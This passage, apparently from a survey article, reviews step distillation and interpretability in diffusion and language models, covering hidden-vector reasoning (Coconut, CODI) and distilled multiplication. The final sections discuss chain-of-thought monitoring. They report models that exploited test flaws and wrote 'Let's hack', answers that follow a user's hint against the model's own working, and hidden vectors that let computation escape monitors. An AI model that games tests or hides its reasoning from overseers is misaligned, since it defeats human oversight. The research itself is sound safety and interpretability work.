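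In a comparison with distilled models under the same protocol, the tuned MDLM scored 44.5 at 64 steps. The distilled version of DUO, another diffusion language model, had a best score of 51.2 across all step counts. DiDi-Instruct, which is distilled from MDLM, beat the tuned MDLM at up to 64 steps, but the tuned MDLM matched or beat it from 128 steps onwards.

Perplexity can be misleading because it also falls when a model repeats itself. Amin and colleagues therefore had an AI judge read the outputs in groups of eight and rate their quality and variety from 0 to 10. At 16 steps, sharpening raised MDLM's quality from 3.85 to 4.36 and its variety from 6.00 to 7.57. In a separate comparison at 16 steps, DiDi-Instruct's perplexity was 4.6 times lower than MDLM's with the standard sampler, but the judge found no difference in quality and rated DiDi-Instruct 2.6 points lower for variety. That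 comparison used only 40 outputs per model at each setting, and people haven't checked the judge's ratings thoroughly.

A model with correct probabilities can still benefit from changing them. Take two binary digits that should agree 70% of the time, and a sampler with two steps. In half of the runs, it fills both digits in the same step, and they agree 50% of the time. In the other half, it fills them one after the other, and they agree 70% of the time, so the average is only 60%. If sharpening raises agreement in the one-after-the-other runs to 90%, the average becomes exactly 70%, and the text has the right statistics even though the predictions are now wrong.

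Sharpening can't fix the city example in a single step, because two equally likely words stay equally likely at any temperature. Random blanks therefore solve a problem that a better sampler can't. But Yoo and colleagues compared their method with others on real text using ordinary sampling at temperature 1, so the advantage they report might be smaller against a tuned teacher.

The sampler result is also limited because Amin and colleagues mainly studied small models writing text without a prompt. The 8-billion-parameter models they tested already choose the most likely word each time, and raising the temperature didn't help. At very few steps, the tuned teacher also has higher perplexity than some students. At 16 steps its perplexity was 102.2, compared with 32.75 in *IDLM*, although the two works may not have scored their samples in the same way.

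Interpretability studies need the tuned teacher as a control. Sharpening doesn't alter the network, so its activations for any given input stay the same. Fluent text in few steps is therefore not evidence that a student computes differently from its teacher. Comparing a 16-step student with a 1,024-step teacher would mix the effects of distillation with those of the step count and the sampler. Running the tuned teacher for 16 steps would help to separate them.

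### The missing comparison

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a study that applies SAEs or layer readouts to a step-distilled text model, so there is no direct comparison with the teacher.

The closest studies change the number of layers or the type of model, not the number of decoding steps. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) applies SAEs trained on GPT-2 to DistilGPT-2, a student with six layers instead of 12. Both models write one token at a time, so they take the same number of steps to write a text of a given length. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines how a model changes when further training turns it from an autoregressive model into a masked diffusion model.

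LLaDA would be a good model to start with. Wang and colleagues have already trained SAEs on it, Zhou and colleagues have produced layer readouts, and Zhang and colleagues have applied T3D to it. Comparing teacher and student should also be easier than with image models, because researchers can give both exactly the same partly filled text.

Researchers could begin with sentences that have two blanks for the same city. If a T3D student avoids mismatched names by favouring one city, the readout should give that city a higher probability at both blanks than it does in the teacher. A student with random blanks should sometimes choose one city and sometimes the other, and they could look for the first layer where features at the two blanks agree.

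## Multiplication learned by removing written reasoning steps

Ordinary language models can also leave a readable record by writing out their working before they answer. Training can remove that record and still leave a model that solves the problem. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied a small network trained this way. It multiplies two four-digit numbers and writes only the answer, and they worked out much of how it does this internally.

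### Deleting the working a few tokens at a time

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced the training method, which starts with a model that writes out its reasoning steps and gradually removes those steps from the training examples. CODI and Coconut instead replace the steps with hidden vectors.

For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360. The model writes every number backwards, units first, so it learns to produce 84 + 063 and then the answer, 804. The next round of training drops the 8, the one after that also drops the 4, and so on from the left. After six deletions, only the question and the answer remain. At every stage the loss has the same form:

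loss = −log P(remaining working and answer | question)

Each round continues from the previous round's weights, so the teacher and the student are the same network at different times. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an older method that used a separate teacher and trained another network to predict the teacher's hidden states. With GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model, it reached only 10% on five-digit multiplication.

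Real runs delete eight tokens per pass through the training data, and they are fragile. In tests on seven-digit numbers, deleting 16 per pass failed, and so did deleting from the right. Two nine-digit runs differed only in their random seed, but only one learned the task. When training succeeds, the method works very well on multiplication, as these results for GPT-2 Small show.

| Task | Writes its working | Never saw any working | Working trained away |
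|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit × 4-digit | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5-digit × 5-digit | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 9-digit × 9-digit | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 41% | 13% | 30% |

The nine-digit problems normally take 246 tokens of working, and the model answers about 11 times faster without them. Deng and colleagues concede that the model also loses its interpretable intermediate steps, and they suggest probing the hidden states to recover them.

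Bai and colleagues used this method on the smallest network they found that learns four-digit multiplication with it but not with ordinary training. The network has two layers, each with four attention heads, which let one position in the text read from earlier ones. They trained it from scratch on 80,800 problems, and it got every answer right on the test set. The same network trained without written reasoning steps got about 1% of answers right. It got 81% of the individual digits right, an average of one and a half wrong digits per answer. Neither training longer without the steps nor using a 12-layer network helped.

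The "can't" in the paper's title is a little too strong. GPT-2 Small reached 29% accuracy without writing out intermediate steps, after pretraining and with ten times as many examples, and a model with two billion parameters has reached 95%.

### Why one digit needs six products

Long multiplication of 364 × 257 gives 93,548. Working column by column, the last three digits are:

- Units: 4×7 = 28. Write 8, carry 2.
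- Tens: 6×7 + 4×5 = 62, plus the carry makes 64. Write 4, carry 6.
- Hundreds: 3×7 + 6×5 + 4×2 = 59, plus the carry makes 65. Write 5, carry 6.

The hundreds digit depends on three products directly and on three more through the carry. In a four-digit problem, the thousands digit depends on ten of the 16 possible products. If a_i and b_j are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0, the rule is

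total_k = carry_(k−1) + sum of all a_i·b_j with i + j = k

digit_k = total_k mod 10

carry_k = total_k / 10, rounded down

The column total, 65 in the hundreds column above, therefore determines both the current digit and the carry into the next column. The network trained without any written steps learned the units, the tens and the leading digit first, and the hundreds later. It never learned the four digits between the hundreds and the leading digit.

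### Storing digit pairs and fetching them later

The successful network seems to split the multiplication between its two layers. In the first layer, each head reads one digit from each number and stores the pair in the activation at the current position. To produce an answer digit, heads in the second layer read the positions that hold the pairs that digit depends on.

The columns above also give the last three digits of 5,364 × 6,257, which is a problem of the right size for this network. According to the attention maps, the pairs for the hundreds digit are in these places:

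| Position in the text | Pairs stored there |
|---|---|
| The 7 of the second number | 3 and 7 |
| The 2 of the second number | 6 and 5, 4 and 2 |
| The first answer digit | 6 and 7, 4 and 5 |

The remaining pair, 4 and 7, affects the hundreds digit only through two carries, and Bai and colleagues aren't sure how the network obtains it.

The network originally learned to write its working row by row, multiplying the whole first number by one digit of the second and adding the result to a running total. Without the written steps, it instead collects digit pairs column by column. The team doesn't report looking for the row results, so they could be present too, but the deleted text is evidently a poor guide to the computation that replaced it.

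Training removed the written steps before the answer, but the network still writes the answer one digit at a time. It makes a separate pass for each digit, with the earlier digits as part of its input.

### Digits as points on two pentagons

A head that reads only two digits produces a weighted sum of their vectors:

output = α·A_i + (1 − α)·B_j

Here A_i and B_j are the vectors for the two digits, and α is the share of attention on the first. Each digit has ten possible vectors, so the head can produce 100 different sums. Adding every point in one set to every point in another gives a Minkowski sum. When the team plotted the outputs, the points formed clusters, and the points within each cluster were arranged in the same pattern as the clusters.

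Any attention head that reads only two digits would produce that pattern, so the discovery is that these heads are so selective. The sum identifies only which two digits a head read. The model must still turn 3 and 7 into 21, and the study, which describes its analysis as partial, doesn't trace where this happens.

The digits have a periodic code. Six components describe most of the code for a digit n: a constant, a sine and a cosine that repeat every ten digits, a sine and a cosine that repeat every five, and (−1)^n, which separates even from odd. In a plot of the final layer, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form a parallel one. This code suits the task because parity and the remainder after division by 5 together determine the last digit of any number. For example, the column total 65 is odd and divisible by 5, so its last digit must be 5.

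The six components fit the final layer with a median score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect, and the digit embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) with 0.84. The 0.84 is less impressive than it looks because fitting six coefficients to ten values gives an average score of about 0.56 even when the values are random. The team also reports perfect fits after adding the remaining frequencies, but the full set would fit any ten numbers perfectly.

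### How strong the evidence is

The claims about the mechanism rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Test | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer digit depends on the right input digits | Change one input digit at random and measure the effect on each answer digit's score | Attribution, by intervening on the input |
| The network computes column totals | Predict the total from second-layer activations, which worked much better than in the failed network | Linear probe |
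| The network stores pairs and fetches them | Average the attention maps over 1,000 problems | Observation |
| Digits have a periodic code and pairs are sums | Plot the activations and fit the components | Observation |

Bai and colleagues report no interventions inside the network, such as activation patching or switching off a head. The storage explanation is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, because an attention map shows where a head attends but not whether this affects the model's answer.

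Patching could test it directly. In 5,464 × 6,257, the pair stored at the 7 should be 4 and 7, and the product's hundreds digit is 2. An analyst could copy the first-layer activation at that position into the run for 5,364 × 6,257. If the network uses the stored pair, the hundreds digit of its answer should change from 5 to 2. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) includes experiments that remove attention heads from arithmetic transformers, so causal tests are feasible at this scale.

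### A training signal based on the column totals

The team did test their explanation of why ordinary training fails. They attached a linear readout to each of two second-layer heads and trained the network to make those readouts predict the column totals:

loss = usual loss + λ·average of (predicted total − true total)²

With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99% without any training on written steps. This is good evidence that the failed network lacked the column totals. It is weaker evidence for the storage mechanism, because the new network worked somewhat differently. It had a similar pattern of stored pairs, but also a head that read all the necessary digits at once. The added training signal also supplies a correct intermediate value for every digit, so it replaces the written steps with another kind of help. The readouts are useful to an analyst because they could stay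 in place after training and show the column total behind each digit, such as 65 for a 5.

Bai and colleagues blame the original failure on long-range dependencies, meaning that an answer digit depends on many distant input digits. Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that these dependencies come from how the problem is set up. Wei arranged the products of binary digits on a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its neighbours. After training on numbers of two to six bits, the network was correct on every test, up to 4,096 bits.

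However, the largest problems took about 4,100 steps, and the network was trained on the correct next grid for each state. This is nearly the reverse of step distillation. The computation became simple and local because it had many steps, and a person can check the whole numbers in every intermediate grid.

### The wrong model for comparison

The study compares a network that can multiply with one that can't, so the differences it found may come from the ability to multiply rather than from the removal of written steps. To find out what removal changes, researchers would need to examine the same two-layer network trained to keep writing out its steps.

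Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) come close to providing half of that comparison in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*. They trained a 12-layer model to write out arithmetic on numbers of up to three digits, including multiplication. Blocking attention from one written step to another hurt predictions more when the first depended on the second than when the two were unrelated. Early in training, the model followed the right procedure but got small sums wrong, and these errors were visible in the text. The model differs too much from the silent network in size, format and accuracy (just over 80%) for a direct comparison.

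*CausalFlip* (2026) does compare all three kinds of training, on questions about cause and effect. On one set of questions, the model with internalised steps had a final-layer activation just before the answer with a cosine similarity of 0.89 to that of the model that writes its steps, and 0.12 to that of the model that never saw steps. This suggests that something carries over from the written reasoning, but similar activations at one position don't show that the two models reach their answers in the same way.

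*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) may provide a better comparison. They trained each network on a mixture of long and short written reasoning, with a marker for the desired length. The same weights can then either write every step or answer at once, so researchers could compare the two modes without differences between networks confounding the results.

### Other tasks and larger models

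As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have independently repeated the multiplication analysis or examined a larger network of this kind in similar detail. The closest other case is parity, the task of deciding whether a hidden subset of the input contains an odd or even number of −1s. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer network on this task, deleting half of the remaining written steps at a time. Each layer learned to combine pairs of results from the layer below, as in the written solution. But the researchers had fixed in advance which layer would handle which level of the solution, so this arrangement is partly their design.

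Without such constraints, the steps may not line up with the layers. Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers to add as many as 25 numbers modulo n, first with written running totals and then without. A single layer was sometimes enough, and for the same number of parameters, wider networks learned more reliably than deeper ones. They infer that the network does much of the computation in parallel. An analyst who looked for the running totals one layer at a time might not find them.

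Their networks also got worse at unfamiliar kinds of input as the written steps disappeared, even when they stayed accurate on familiar ones. Lin, Xie and colleagues similarly found, in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, that models reasoning without written steps can rely on a pattern in the training problems and fail on other problems. A network may therefore use a readable mechanism on familiar problems but a different one on unfamiliar problems.

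Multiplication is an unusually easy case because the analyst knows in advance which intermediate values to look for. Word problems have no single formula like the one for column totals. Mistral 7B solved 51% of GSM8K word problems after training removed its written steps, compared with 68% when it wrote them out, and it isn't known what replaced them. *LLMs do not think step by step in implicit reasoning* reports that probes of large models answering without written steps found hardly any trace of the intermediate results. If such models compute their answers in another way, an analyst has to discover what the intermediate values are before testing for them.

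## Reasoning distilled into hidden vectors

The multiplication network has to do its intermediate calculations in the passes that read the question and write the answer. Coconut and CODI, two other methods of removing written reasoning, replace the written steps with a few additional passes, often six, that each produce a hidden vector instead of a word. Researchers have found recognisable intermediate results in many of these vectors, but they have had much more trouble showing that the model uses those results.

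### How the methods work

A language model normally turns its final activation into a word and reads that word back in on the next pass. Coconut and CODI leave out the word:

next input = g(final activation)

In Coconut, g leaves the activation unchanged, and in CODI, g is a small two-layer network. A marker switches the model to producing vectors, and after a fixed number of them another marker switches it back to ordinary text.

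As Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) explain in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Coconut's training begins with a model that writes out its reasoning. Each stage replaces one more written step with a vector, until only vectors are left. CODI has no stages. It trains a teacher that writes its reasoning and a student that produces vectors, both at once and with the same weights. In outline, the loss is

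loss = teacher's error on reasoning and answer + student's error on answer + |h_teacher − h_student|

where h is the activation just before the answer, for instance at the colon in "The answer is:". The last term adjusts only the student.

CODI therefore compares the hidden activations of teacher and student directly, unlike the image-distillation objectives. But it does so only at a single position after the reasoning ends, so the loss doesn't specify what any of the six vectors should contain. An extension called SIM-CoT specifies this by training a decoder to reconstruct each written step from its vector.

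Dilgren and Wiegreffe compared the methods on GPT-2 Small and on Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. The maths problems were school word problems, with the reasoning written as equations. The logic puzzles, called ProsQA, ask whether something belongs to a category, given a set of interlinked statements such as "every X is a Y". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | GPT-2, maths | GPT-2, logic | Llama, maths | Llama, logic |
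|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 16.8 | 76.0 | 30.1 | 87.8 |
| Written reasoning | 41.6 | 74.2 | 59.4 | 95.2 |
| Coconut | 33.1 | 98.0 | 35.7 | 97.6 |
| CODI | 42.2 | 81.6 | 56.0 | 99.0 |

The logic scores seem to support the Coconut paper's idea that the model might explore many branches of a puzzle in parallel, because a vector could represent several options while a written word commits the model to one.

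### Does the answer need the vectors?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the closing marker early, after zero to five vectors. On the logic puzzles, the answer almost never changed, even with no vectors. The models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it. On maths, every model needed at least some of its vectors.

The high logic scores come from training rather than from the hidden vectors. When the researchers trained models to answer in all three ways with the same weights, using the vectors changed accuracy on logic by at most 0.4 points compared with answering immediately. So a search carried out in the vectors can't explain the high scores, though the model may still search while it reads the question.

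In that experiment's maths tests, reasoning with vectors raised one CODI model's score by 5.9 points and one Coconut model's by 0.9 compared with answering directly, but lowered the other two models' scores by 2.4 and 0.3. Written reasoning beat the vectors in all four models, by 3.5 to 29.3 points. A model trained only with vectors may therefore come to depend on them for maths while gaining little over answering directly.

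That dependence can be strong. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) removed all the vectors from versions of GPT-2 Small. Coconut's maths accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI's from 41.8% to 25.6%, while their logic scores barely changed. But a version of Coconut whose training kept mixing in other stages improved without its vectors, from 30.8% to 39.1%. That is close to the 41.9% scored by the model trained on written reasoning, so this version may have gone back to writing out its steps, as the early stages taught it to.

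### Reading a solution out of the vectors

A readable solution is therefore most likely to be found in maths problems. In one test problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the task is to work out how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take her. The written solution has three steps: 30 minutes for the crosswords, 40 for the sudokus, and 70 in total. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to the vectors of the GPT-2 Coconut model, 30, 40 and 70 each ranked first at a different position, in that order.

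To check this at scale, the researchers kept the ten most likely tokens at each position and searched backwards from the answer for a solution in which each result appeared after the numbers used to compute it. For correctly answered problems, the search found a complete valid solution 93% of the time in the GPT-2 Coconut model and 65% to 71% of the time in the other three models. For incorrectly answered problems, it found the correct solution only 24% to 36% of the time. Solutions taken from other problems turned up at most 8% of the time, even with five tries.

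These rates are high, but the search makes it easy for right answers to pass. It accepts numbers from the question as if the vectors had contained them. Without that allowance, the rate falls to 65% for the GPT-2 Coconut model and to between 8% and 17% for the others, which mostly encode results and not the numbers that produced them. A one-step problem also passes automatically if the model got it right, because its numbers are in the question and its result is the answer.

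The gap between right and wrong answers also comes partly from how the search works. The search first checks whether the correct answer is among the ten likeliest tokens at the answer position. Right answers always pass this check, while wrong ones pass only 46.5% to 56.0% of the time. Among the wrong answers that pass, the implied rate of finding the rest of the solution is between 43% and 77%, which is much closer to the rate for right answers. Borrowed solutions go through the same check with the wrong final number, so their low rate is less reassuring than it looks.

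A second method works without the known solution. It guesses which calculation a vector encodes, changes one number in the question, and checks whether the vector's top number changes as expected. If the vector seems to encode 3 × 10 = 30, changing the 3 to a 4 should turn the 30 into a 40. On 460 suitable problems, this method produced a full solution for 93% of the GPT-2 Coconut model's right answers when each step had to pass at least one of three checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The share was far lower for wrong answers, by up to 62 percentage points.

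This is stronger evidence, since it shows that the vectors respond to the question in the right way. As Dilgren and Wiegreffe note, it still doesn't show that the answer depends on the vectors. They also suspect that the vectors are readable because the models were trained on written solutions, and that models which learned to reason in vectors from the start might be much harder to read. Readability may also depend on model size, since the rate for Coconut fell by as much as 49 points in the larger Llama model, although CODI's hardly changed.

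### Why long calculations leave only their last steps

Word problems vary too much to show when the steps disappear. Liang and Pan (2026) built a cleaner test in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, training a three-layer CODI model to repeat one small calculation:

s_1 = x_1

s_t = s_(t−1)·x_t + 1 (mod 50)

With the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate value is 55 mod 50 = 5, and the answer is 5·4 + 1 = 21.

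On two-step problems like this one, the logit lens found the intermediate value at all six vectors. The researchers then used activation patching to test which positions affected the answer. They changed the second input, which made the answer wrong, and copied in activations from the correct run. Copying at the opening marker restored every correct answer, at the first vector about 80%, and at the second about 70%. Copying at the later vectors restored none, even though the intermediate value was just as readable there.

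The later copies are still of some use. When Liang and Pan let the answer draw on only one vector, any one of the first four recovered most of the accuracy. The model seems to keep spare copies but normally use the early ones. The last input bypasses the vectors and goes straight to the answer position, where the model combines it with the intermediate value.

On three-step problems, both intermediate values appeared in the vectors. On problems with four or more steps, only the last one or two appeared, even when there were 31 steps. Giving the model as many as 20 vectors did not produce a longer chain. When the calculation used a prime number such as 41 instead of 50, no intermediate values appeared.

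Liang and Pan explain this by how much of the past a calculation forgets. Multiply 3 and 8 by 10, and both give 30 (mod 50). After that step, it no longer matters which of the two the model had. In general, multiplying by x merges states in groups of d, where d is the greatest common divisor of x and 50. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 merge some states, so the chance that none of the last five steps does so is

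(20/49)^5 ≈ 1%

When intermediate states merge, a model can often summarize the early steps roughly and track only the last few carefully. With a prime modulus, states never merge, and the answer depends on every input. The same difference appeared when the arithmetic was replaced with lookup tables that either merged states or kept them apart, so it isn't specific to prime numbers.

The account is persuasive about why some problems are easier, but less persuasive about what happened in the hard cases. A single merging step may discard very little information, since multiplying by 2 still leaves 25 possible states. Accuracy also dropped sharply with prime numbers, and if the model can't do the calculation, the missing values don't mean that they are hidden.

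In a side experiment, removing the term that matches the student's activation to the teacher's left the readable values in place. When the teacher was also no longer trained to write its steps, the values disappeared. The vectors in this model are apparently readable because the same weights also learn to write the steps, not because of the activation matching, which is the distillation that CODI is named for.

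### Patterns that turn up where they shouldn't

If feeding vectors back produces a parallel search or a hidden scratchpad, a model without that feedback shouldn't show one. Aswal and colleagues tested this with a control that went through Coconut's training stages but received fixed, learned tokens instead of its own activations. On the logic puzzles, the control showed the same supposed search as Coconut, with probability gradually concentrating on the branches that lead to the target. The Coconut version with mixed-up stages kept the feedback but showed the opposite pattern.

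On maths, the control's extra positions contained correct intermediate results more often than CODI's vectors did. But the control depended on them less, since removing them lowered its accuracy by only 5 points, compared with 16 for CODI.

This rules out feedback as the source of the patterns, but the patterns could still be useful. The control also has extra positions to compute in and learned from the same written steps, so both models may be working out intermediate results in those positions.

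The same sceptical work by Aswal and colleagues also provides some of the best evidence for the optimists. They used activation patching, copying activations from one problem into a run on another and measuring how much of the first problem's output this recovered. Copying the hidden vectors recovered nothing on logic problems. But in both Coconut and CODI, copying all the vectors together on maths problems recovered more than copying the activations for the question did. On maths, then, the vectors must carry information about the particular problem that affects the answer.

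Aswal and colleagues then looked for the directions within each vector that most affect the loss. Removing these directions lowered accuracy on maths, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. On logic, removing them didn't affect accuracy, but strengthening them many times over could still change Coconut's answers. Evidently, a vector can influence an answer without being necessary for it. The researchers therefore prefer to ask how much a vector matters rather than whether the model uses it.

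Even where the vectors matter, they don't behave like successive lines of working. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one vector at a time to zero in models with up to 4 billion parameters. Zeroing a vector changed 10% to 20% of maths answers or more in several models, but mostly fewer than 10% of answers to common-sense questions. Larger models changed their answers less. They also measured how a change at one step altered the answer the model would give at each later step. In written reasoning, most of the influence went to the next step. Among the vectors, it often skipped steps, and in Coconut it often went straight from an early vector to the last. An analyst who reads the six vectors in order may be imposing a sequence the model doesn't follow.

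Whether a vector holds several answers at once is just as hard to settle, because the result depends on how the answers are read out. Li and colleagues took yes-or-no questions that a model sometimes answered yes and sometimes no, and measured its support for each answer at every vector. When they scored the answers in the model's usual format, the model seemed to commit early. A separate probe of the same vectors found support for both answers until the final step.

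Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) treat the vectors as a moving point in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* and compare the sizes of successive moves:

λ = log(size of this move / size of the previous move)

If the point moves 4 units and then 2, λ is about −0.69. A negative value means the path is settling down. In tests of GPT-2 models on 8,792 maths problems, the researchers found that CODI's moves tended to shrink, while Coconut's grew suddenly around the third step. They interpret this as CODI committing to one path and Coconut exploring several.

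Six vectors give only five moves and four ratios, which is weak evidence for calling anything a stable attractor. Li and colleagues also found the reverse with their probe, which showed more support for both answers in CODI than in Coconut, although on different questions. Duraipandian and colleagues disturbed only the input, by adding noise to it. They accept that linking the shape of the path to reasoning would take causal tests, so for now "exploring" means only that a move is large.

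### Swapping the vectors in larger models

Most of this work used models with a billion parameters or fewer. Studies of larger models began to appear in the second half of 2026, and several tested what happens when a model is given vectors other than its own.

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to choose chess moves using four vectors. In *Reasoning or Just Prompting?*, Lu, Li and Bian (2026) studied LatentChem, which describes and improves molecules. *CALR* (2026) includes a similar test of the latent reasoner RoT. Kshirsagar also discusses Switch, an 8-billion-parameter maths model that its developers tested only on problems it had solved with its vectors.

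| Model and measure | Normal | Replacement | Change when replaced | Change when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, legal chess moves | 58% | One fixed vector | 0 | −1 point |
| LatentChem, match with reference description | 0.156 | Another molecule's vectors | −0.002 | −0.095 |
| RoT, accuracy | 43% | Another example's vectors | −1 point | −42 points |
| Switch, accuracy | 100% | Random vector of equal size | −9.5 points | −19 points |

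RoT performs very poorly without its vectors, but it does just as well when a constant replaces them. The vectors act as a signal that the model needs in order to answer, but they contain no information about the problem that it depends on.

In LatentChem, the hidden vectors seem to act as a signal that controls the format of the response. Without them, the model wrote a median of five numbered steps and then an answer of about 17 words, instead of the usual 123. The total length hardly changed. The score fell because it covers only the final answer, even though a judge model found no clear difference in chemical correctness. When the model's own vectors were replaced with a single set averaged over 40 other molecules, it kept at least 96.7% of its normal score on all seven tasks. Yet Lu and colleagues could read information about the molecule from the model's own vectors. LatentChem also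 passes that information along a separate route, but the fixed vectors worked for descriptions even when the researchers bypassed that route.

The model produces almost the same four vectors for every chess position, so they contain little to interpret. Vectors for different boards had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. But this experiment is a poor test of reasoning, because the model found the best move only 9% to 10% of the time, about as often as picking legal moves at random, so there may have been no useful reasoning for the vectors to hold.

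The chess experiments also show a problem with setting vectors to zero. Random noise did no harm, but zeros cut the share of legal moves from 58% to 9%. Zero vectors don't occur in training, and they can disrupt the model's output even when it doesn't use the information in the vectors. Some of the changed answers that Li and colleagues recorded may have the same cause.

In *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning*, Huang and Qi (2026) tried to control the vectors in Coconut-style versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7B. They could easily read the sentiment or political stance of a text from the vectors. But pushing the last vector towards the opposite stance affected the next word much less than the same push during written reasoning: 27 to 70 times less in Llama-3.1 and 9 to 14 times less in Llama-2. They attribute this to a gap between the vectors and the text that follows. A simpler possibility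 is that the models had learned to ignore their vectors, since they were trained on ProsQA, a set of puzzles that smaller models can solve without using their vectors. Repeating the test on models trained on maths would help to decide between these explanations.

The evidence clearly favours the sceptics on logic puzzles and chemistry. The optimists have a better case on maths. In GPT-2 models, copying vectors from one problem into another brings back much of the first problem's answer, and Switch loses accuracy when random vectors replace its own. The task probably explains much of the difference. Solving Carmen's problem requires the number 30, which a vector from another problem is unlikely to supply. By contrast, a written explanation of a chess move may contain nothing that determines the move. It is too early to say that larger models use their vectors less, because most studies of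 larger models also changed the task.

### The teacher's text isn't the whole story either

It would be unfair to hold the vectors to a standard that written reasoning doesn't meet. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B to use hints, such as a user saying what they think the answer is. They counted a model as relying on a hint if adding the hint changed the model's answer to match it.

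When the model that writes out its reasoning relied on a hint in maths, its answer contradicted its last written step 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. For example, its working might end in 60 while its answer was 75, the number the user had suggested. The working was readable, but the answer didn't come from it. On common-sense questions, a mismatch was visible in only 26% of such cases. The model usually wrote a plausible argument for the suggested answer instead.

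So the teacher's text can mislead in the same way as a readable vector, but anyone can compare its last line with the answer. Making that comparison for the student requires a working readout of its hidden vectors. On maths, the logit lens often recovered numbers from the right calculation, but on common-sense questions it mostly gave unreadable fragments. The decoder that SIM-CoT trains to read the vectors did no better on those questions, and began every step it decoded with the word "People".

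## What an auditor can still check after distillation

Comparing a model's answer with the last line of its written reasoning can expose one kind of misbehaviour, although it doesn't explain how the model reached the answer. That makes it more useful to an auditor than to an analyst, who wants to understand how the model works. An auditor has to find or rule out a particular unwanted behaviour, such as a planted trigger, a copied training photograph or a plan to cheat on a test. An analyst who can explain 90% of a network's activity has done well, but the behaviour an auditor is looking for may be in the other 10%. However, an auditor can use a detector that nobody understands, as long as someone has measured its error rates.

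The simplest way to audit a model is to check only its outputs, and this takes less compute after step distillation. If an auditor generates n pictures and none of them is bad, the true rate of bad pictures is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. With 50,000 passes through the network, SDXL produces 1,000 pictures at 25 steps with guidance, which uses two passes per step, so the limit is 0.3%. One-step SDXL Turbo produces 50,000 pictures, so the limit is 0.006%.

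These limits cover only the kinds of prompt the auditor tried. Ordinary prompts can miss a behaviour with a rare trigger, however many are tried, and Barez and colleagues warn that behavioural tests are not robust to models that pretend to be well behaved. A clean result for the student also doesn't show that the teacher is clean, because a distribution-matching student may never make some kinds of picture that its teacher makes.

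Other checks need more than the outputs, and removing steps affects them differently.

| What the auditor needs | Example | Effect of removing steps |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate outputs | Checking half-finished pictures or written reasoning | Most or all of the material disappears |
| Activations | Running a classifier on one layer | The activations remain, but the teacher's classifier may not work on them |
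| Weights | Looking for concepts that training strengthened | The weights remain, but distillation has changed many at once |
| The teacher | Comparing both models on the same input | Distillation adds differences unrelated to the behaviour |

### Checks on half-finished pictures

A content check can use the clean-image prediction to stop a run before the picture is finished. In a 50-step SDXL run, a classifier could look for forbidden content after about 15 steps, once the overall structure is visible, and stopping there would save the other 35. In a four-step student, the check could run after one pass. In a one-step student, the first prediction is the finished picture, so an early check is the same as checking the output.

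Tests for memorised training images may be less reliable after distillation. One sign of memorisation is that a prompt gives nearly the same picture for every seed. But Gandikota and Bau found that few-step students also produce similar pictures across seeds for ordinary prompts, so a threshold chosen for SDXL would probably flag too many of the students' pictures.

A test could instead look for prompts that change the network's prediction unusually strongly compared with an empty prompt. Distillation would probably disturb this test too, because many students have guidance built in, and Ziv and Sharif found that guidance by itself strengthens a prompt's effect.

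These are inferences from experiments that didn't study memorisation. An auditor who uses either test on a student should set new thresholds with prompts that reproduce training images in that student, because the prompts that do so in the teacher may not work in the student.

### What written reasoning gives an auditor

In language models, the visible steps can reveal intentions as well as results. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag suspicious plans, so that the developer can block or review the action. When models have exploited a flaw in a test or obeyed malicious instructions on a website, their reasoning has often contained explicit statements of what they were doing, such as "Let's hack".

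Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning can work: models sometimes need to write it out, and they often do so even when they don't need to. The first reason is stronger because it follows from how a transformer works. Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back in. A calculation with enough sequential steps must therefore go through the text, where people can usually read it. The text may still omit the incriminating part, and some harmful actions may need little reasoning.

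Removing the written steps can weaken this argument in two ways. The multiplication network from earlier answers without showing its working, but its layers still limit how much sequential computation it can do between one written digit and the next. An auditor can measure what such a model can do without writing. Coconut and CODI remove this limit, because each hidden vector carries information from the last layer back to the first. In a 12-layer model, six vectors allow 72 more layers of sequential computation without any written words. Korbak and colleagues list this kind of design among the threats to monitoring.

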